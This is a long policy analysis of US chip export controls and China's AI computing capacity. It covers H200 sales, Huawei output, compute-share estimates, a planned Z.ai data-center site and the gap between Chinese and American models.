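McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That was reasonable in December 2025, but it fits the following year less well. Washington offered the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, and 11 months later Beijing was still blocking most imports. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it more likely wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips, even if that left its own AI companies short of computing power.

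The government's five-year, 2-trillion-yuan data center plan goes further than discouraging purchases by requiring that domestic companies supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, Gao reports. The plan is meant to extend the use of AI in areas from healthcare to city management.

This guaranteed market could be worth roughly 210 billion yuan ($31 billion) a year to domestic suppliers. The estimate assumes that about two thirds of the plan's average 400 billion yuan a year pays for computing equipment, as in Epoch AI's standard cost estimate, and that 80% of the equipment is Chinese. That is two to three times Huawei's present chip sales by the estimate above. The actual sum could be quite different, because the 80% may not refer to spending and the money may arrive late. But if it is close to this estimate, Chinese chipmakers will have more state-backed orders than they can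 fill, regardless of US policy.

The size of the controls' effect is harder to estimate. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia once held 95% of the Chinese market, and if Chinese makers had sold only the remaining 5% in 2025, they would have shipped 200,000. The controls therefore account for at most about 88% of their sales. The real share must be lower, because Chinese chips improved over those years and Beijing might have restricted Nvidia anyway. The effect of the controls would be close to zero if Beijing had been just as strict without them, but it is difficult to see why it would have restricted Nvidia in 2023, when Chinese companies had few alternatives. Most plausibly, the controls started the shift to Chinese chips and Beijing's purchasing policy now sustains it.

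The controls probably made Huawei's chips worse while giving China's own factories a large customer that cannot go elsewhere. Without any restrictions, Huawei could have ordered its processors from TSMC and its high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, and it would probably have made more and better Ascend chips. It would also have had less reason to order from SMIC and CXMT.

Chinese officials and companies don't act as though the controls have helped them overall. In July 2026, Graylin's contacts in Shanghai asked for access to TSMC, which they thought would be easier to get than extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. They thought China was about five years from having usable machines of its own. An industry that had benefited overall from the controls would have little reason to ask for this, though the companies that want better chips now are not necessarily the ones that benefit from protection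 from foreign competition.

### Would selling H200s slow Huawei?

If the controls helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, letting Nvidia back into China might weaken Huawei. This is Nvidia's main argument for selling the H200. Huang told the Associated Press that the United States should protect its security but also "compete" and "maximize our exports". In his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. The H200 fits both principles, because Chinese labs that buy it keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and send no money to Huawei, while American companies have already moved on to Blackwell and Rubin.

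McGuire argues that H200 sales would mainly give China more computing power. He estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would provide more than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he assumed very high Chinese output, with Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Those chips would equal about 1.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while the H200s would equal 3 million. Epoch AI has since forecast that Huawei can make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory, which supports his conclusion.

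If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split McGuire's hypothetical three million chips equally, each would have 750,000 H100e, well above the 270,000 to 476,000 that Z.ai's site could hold when full. Companies sought licenses for a similar number, 3.4 million chips. The 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May would alone roughly match the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Whether these chips would add to Chinese ones or replace them depends on how much computing Chinese companies want. As long as demand exceeds domestic supply, an imported H200 fills part of the shortage and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei loses sales only once the shortage is gone:

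Domestic sales lost = imports − (demand − domestic supply)

If the result is negative, Huawei and its rivals lose no sales, and their lost sales can't exceed their production. Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The table shows how much of that would go unsold if buyers always preferred the H200 and Beijing didn't interfere.

| Chinese demand in 2026 (H100e) | Sales lost with 880,000 H200s | Sales lost with 3 million H200s |
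|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | about 480,000 | all 1.1 million |
| 3 million | none | all 1.1 million |
| 5 million | none | none |

Nobody knows the true demand, but several signs suggest it is well above domestic supply. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press in June that demand still exceeded supply. Huang conceded to the Senate in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If the 3.4 million chips in the license applications reflected real orders on top of Chinese chips, total demand would be about 4.5 million H100e. Companies often ask for more than they expect to get, so counting only half of the chips in the applications may be more realistic. Total demand would then be about 2.8 million H100e.

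Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers can't get enough good domestic chips, since they would not otherwise pay so much more for American ones. A Chinese university's procurement result from October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about four times the roughly 110,000 yuan that a 910C board cost in September, even though the 910C has roughly three quarters of the H200's rated 16-bit speed. Mainland quotes for a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year. However, one purchase and one quote don't establish a market price.

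At the volumes Washington had approved by May, the H200s would almost certainly have added to China's computing and taken few sales from Huawei. At three million H200s, both sides could be right. With demand of 2.8 million H100e, Huawei and its Chinese rivals would lose their customers, but China would still have about two and a half times as much new computing as without the imports. Nvidia can't take Huawei's customers until it has sold China enough chips to end the shortage.

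This calculation leaves out two effects that could hurt Huawei sooner. More H200s would push down the high prices Huawei can charge during a shortage, leaving it less to invest. Labs would also be more likely to keep their best engineers on Nvidia's CUDA software, which would slow the improvement of Huawei's CANN. Both effects are plausible, but a government prepared to spend trillions of yuan could replace lost profits more easily than lost engineering feedback.

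Beijing can also prevent most of the harm to Huawei by controlling how many H200s it lets in, as it did in 2026. It can admit enough American chips to ease its labs' shortage and stop before Huawei loses customers. McGuire's concern and Huang's hope both depend on Beijing allowing large sales, which it has so far shown no sign of doing.

### A lead now or dependence later

People who accept all of these estimates can still disagree about the sales because they want different things from the controls. Selling H200s works against the aim of keeping Chinese labs behind over the next two or three years, because the labs get the extra computing power immediately. That aim makes most sense to people who expect the next few generations of AI to matter most. Those who expect the competition to last for decades may care more about whether China still depends on American chips in 2035, and could reasonably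 accept some loss now to prevent Huawei from becoming a lasting rival.

It will be hard to make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia again now that they know their supply can be cut off. Nvidia's legal sales to China have stopped twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026. A Chinese company that planned its next data center around Nvidia would be betting that this won't happen again. Graylin found that Huawei has accepted its own blacklisting as permanent, and He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". Washington can use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off supplies, and each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

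Selling H200s would therefore make China dependent on American chips later only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy them even when Chinese chips were available, and if both governments kept the trade open for years. Neither condition is met at present. Without them, the sales would give China more computing power now and leave Huawei with most of its guaranteed customers.

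## What does the site change in the compute race between the US and China?

Even a full Z.ai site would hardly change the compute balance between the US and China. With Ascend 910Cs, it would hold about 476,000 H100e, roughly 2% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and with 950DTs the share would be about 1%. The chips wouldn't add to China's total, because Huawei would have made them anyway and sold them to other buyers. A full site would matter much more for Z.ai's standing among AI labs and for the number of users Chinese companies can serve.

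### How much computing does each country have?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that chips go into service three months after they are sold. Each country's share depends on whether one counts the chips located there, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies can use.

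| What is counted | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips have gone since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owned them at the end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Who could use them, including rented and smuggled chips | – | About 14% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and data on Chinese production. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The same article puts China's share at 18% by number of chips, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its main figures match Epoch AI's.

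The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to divide known chip sales among owners. The 5% figure for China is a minimum because it excludes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and every Chinese brand except Huawei.

The 14% is based on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e from all sources. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need for training and use, is nearly the same. ChinaTalk calculates its 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million by adding the low ends and the high ends of its four components. This range is probably too wide, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either limit.

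Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the world's computing was in the United States at the end of 2025, which would mean the country had some 15 million H100e. That would be more than five times China's total, or between three and eight times across ChinaTalk's range.

The compute gap between the US and China is growing. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100e in the second and third quarters of 2026, based on Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together with Nvidia's 23 million and Huawei's output, that means the world will add at least 27 million H100e this year. The United States received 78% of new computing in the first half, according to yam News, and the same share of the whole year's chips would be about 21 million H100e.

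China will add around 1.5 million. Its own factories should supply about 1.1 million, and smugglers perhaps 300,000 if they match 2025. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed H200 sales would add about 80,000, at $30,000 per chip. If the amount rented abroad stays the same, the American lead will grow from about five to one at the end of 2025 to about eight to one at the end of 2026.

### Where does China's computing come from?

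Only about a third of the computing in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from Chinese chips. American companies designed nearly all the rest.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

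Legal imports are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which provide only 224,000 H100e of computing power. The 116,000 H800s they bought before October 2023 provide more than half as much computing power as the H20s, with less than a tenth as many chips.

Estimates of smuggling are much less reliable. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each unknown quantity, drew values from those ranges 200,000 times, and took the median. Its estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e, but rose 30% to 312,000 after news broke that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which cases are discovered. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100e with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but it notes that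 each group's median lies well within the other's range.

Trade data offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 80,000 chips, or up to 200,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells. Malaysia is one of several smuggling routes, so totals of several hundred thousand are believable.

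The amount of computing that China rents is the least certain figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the computing that cloud companies could rent to anyone after serving the leading American labs. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. The largest item ChinaTalk lists is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

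The delay in sending data between countries is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to Chinese companies using these machines for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted they could for that reason. During training, most of the data moves between chips in the same building, and the researchers in Beijing mostly send instructions. According to a Reuters report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and gives priority to overseas providers.

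Moonshot expects that without overseas computing, the time between its model releases would at least double, to a year or more, The Business Times reported. If computing alone set the pace and each model needed the same amount of it, this would mean that Moonshot gets at least half of its training capacity from abroad.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers therefore threatens a larger source of computing power than all of China's chip factories had supplied when ChinaTalk made its count. Early market signs suggest the rule is having some effect. Asian data centers have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October, according to The Business Times. But one month of prices is weak evidence, and existing operators have until February to get licenses.

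If China lost all the computing it rents abroad, it would need two to four full sites like Z.ai's to replace it. Several large data centers with Chinese chips could therefore open in 2027 while the total computing available to Chinese labs stayed flat or fell.

### How many such sites would change the ratio?

By the estimates above, the United States will have about 36 million H100e at the end of 2026, and China will be able to use 4.3 million. The table shows how many extra one-gigawatt sites China would need to reduce the American lead. The chips for these sites would have to be in addition to those Chinese factories are already expected to make.

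| American lead | Extra computing China needs (H100e) | Sites with Ascend 910C | Sites with Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 (expected) | – | – | – |
| 6 to 1 | 1.7 million | 4 | 6 |
| 4 to 1 | 4.7 million | 10 | 17 |
| Parity | 31.7 million | 67 | 117 |

One additional site would reduce the US lead in compute only from about 8.4:1 to between 7.5:1 and 7.9:1. Four to six sites would make a noticeable difference, but they would require 2.4 million to 3.5 million additional Ascend chips, and Huawei is expected to make about 1.5 million in all of 2026.

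The United States adds 21 million H100e of computing a year, equivalent to a full Z.ai site every five to eight days.

### A full site and the leading labs

National totals can mislead, because no lab can use all of a country's chips. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power for at least one lab to match the best American ones. On this view, China needs one or two very large clusters rather than national parity, and the Z.ai site might be one of them.

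The American figures below are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers research, training and inference.

| Lab | Computing in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, December 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
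| SpaceXAI, December 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Z.ai, if its site were full | 270,000–476,000 | – |
| Z.ai's 100,000 domestic chips, August 2026 | 50,000–76,000 | – |

If the site had been full in July 2026, Z.ai would have had about as much computing as OpenAI had at the end of 2024, when OpenAI used some 386,000 H100 equivalents. That would have put Z.ai roughly a year and a half behind, close enough to train very good models. The domestic chips that Z.ai has reported provide less computing than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, but Z.ai also rents computing, so its real position is somewhat better.

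Harithas expected this strategy of concentration to work for a few years and then fail, because a single leading model might need millions of chips by 2030. OpenAI's spending is consistent with that forecast, as it has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. A Chinese lab that reached OpenAI's 2024 level with one site would need several more within a year or two to avoid falling further behind.

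### Electricity and money

China's clearest advantage is electricity. Gordon reports that power costs less there than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has invested in power plants and transmission lines, and that new American data centers often face political resistance over their power and water use. American developers can also wait years for a grid connection, and some install their own gas turbines in the meantime. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 50 gigawatts. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which on average deliver well below their rated capacity, but the gap is still very large.

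China needs this advantage because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11% when measured in gigawatts. That is about twice the share Epoch AI gives when it measures the same ownership data in computing power.

US companies have more money as well as better chips. In 2025 Microsoft made about $110 billion of capital investments, Google $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, while Oracle spent $35 billion in the four quarters to November, according to Epoch AI. Together they spent about $77 billion a quarter, not counting Amazon, which spent the most, though partly on warehouses. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The gap in revenue is even wider. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from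 AI, according to Epoch AI, so they have much less income to pay for chips.

China is limited by its supply of chips, while the United States is increasingly limited by power. All the AI chips that Chinese factories make in 2026 would use about 3.4 gigawatts, which is little for China's grid. The computing that the United States adds that year would need about 17 gigawatts for IT equipment at Blackwell's efficiency, plus several more for cooling. If a lack of power delayed a year's worth of American chips by an extra three months, more than 5 million H100e would sit idle, which is more than all the computing China can use. American grid delays could therefore affect the ratio between American and Chinese computing far more than the Z.ai site does, although the United States would still be adding computing much faster than China.

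Power could become the deciding limit only if China had far more chips. Matching this year's American additions would take 44 gigawatts of electricity with 910Cs or 78 gigawatts with 950DTs. China could plausibly supply that much within a few years if it made this a priority, but it would also need 29 million to 44 million Ascends, 20 to 30 times what Huawei makes now. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could, on very favorable assumptions, produce 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. If power shortages had by then held American additions near their 2026 level, the two countries would be adding similar amounts, and electricity could decide which one pulled ahead. That could plausibly happen around 2030 at the earliest, and only if Chinese chipmaking goes very well and American power supply falls short.

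### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from the chip figures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each leading model with downloadable weights, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

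Other measures mostly show a wider gap. They compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States because Chinese labs make the strongest open models.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
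| *How far behind are open models?*, nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis, eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the gap looks smaller partly because developers prepare for well-known tests. They can train a model on questions like those in a public test, but this is harder to do for a private one. Three months is therefore best read as a low estimate of the gap.

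The gap also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but it falls another day behind every day until a better open model replaces it, so the average gap depends on how often Moonshot releases a new model. A lab that starts each cycle two months behind is on average five months behind if it releases a major model every six months, and eight months behind if it releases one every year. Smaller updates and releases from other Chinese labs would partly narrow the gap between major releases. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, which is in line with this arithmetic.

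### Why are the models closer than the chips?

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, an eightfold difference in computing power equals more than two years of growth. A gap that large doesn't explain how Chinese labs can be only a few months behind in models.

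Most American computing power doesn't train leading models. Epoch AI estimates that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a combined total of less than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its share to serve customers. A Chinese lab can keep computing power for training by serving fewer people, as Moonshot did in July when it turned away new subscribers. To the extent that labs do this, the controls reduce what Chinese companies can sell before reducing the quality of their best models.

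Another explanation for the closeness is efficiency. Graylin told DW that the chip restrictions had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". If efficiency accounts for most of the closeness, tighter controls would achieve less than the chip totals suggest, because labs would keep finding ways to get more out of the chips they have. But efficiency alone would have to make up for a very large shortage.

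American officials stress distillation instead. The White House accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). TechCentral.ie reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also suggested Moonshot had got around the controls on Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation saves Chinese labs scarce computing power because the American company's chips generate the training data. Other Chinese labs can then distill from the resulting model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* disputes that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed a fundamentally better approach to AI.

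Chip controls can't prevent distillation. American companies have to do that by detecting and blocking suspicious customers, and such blocking reportedly contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because a lab that learns from another company's model will find it hard to get far ahead of that model.

The timing of Moonshot's releases does not so far suggest that the safeguards have widened the gap. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But Moonshot may have collected its data before the safeguards improved, and two releases are too few to show a trend. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American labs clamping down on chips and distillation at the same time. If the gap widens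 in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which restriction caused it.

The true gap may also be larger than the gap between released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Chinese labs can hold models back too, but they have less computing power to build stronger ones in private. If American labs' unreleased models are several months ahead of their products, the controls are preserving more of a lead than the public comparison shows. Outsiders also can't distill a model that a lab holds back.

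Kimi K3's use of rented American chips is another explanation, and all of these explanations can be partly true. A gap of a few months between US and Chinese models therefore doesn't by itself show that the chip controls have failed.

### Serving many users

Training the best model requires one very large cluster for a few months, while serving many users depends on total computing capacity throughout the year, which can be spread over many sites. China's cheap electricity, plentiful buildings and Huawei chips all help more with serving than with training.

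A full Z.ai site could serve some 300 million to 550 million people if it used as much computing power per user as OpenAI, which served around a billion users with about half of its 1.74 million H100e. This is a rough estimate, since Chinese chips fall further short of their rated speed than American chips do, and users of AI agents need much more computing power than people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day. Comparing chips by rated speed may also overstate how well Huawei's chips run agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI, and most of the new chips were American designs.

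Chinese models are already popular abroad. In one week in July, they accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, Gordon reported. But developers on OpenRouter are a small and price-conscious part of the market, and their use of Chinese models doesn't necessarily require Chinese computing, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Airbnb told Gordon that it ran the few Chinese models it used through approved providers in the United States. Controls on chips sold to China can't limit this kind of use, because these providers can buy all the American chips they can afford.
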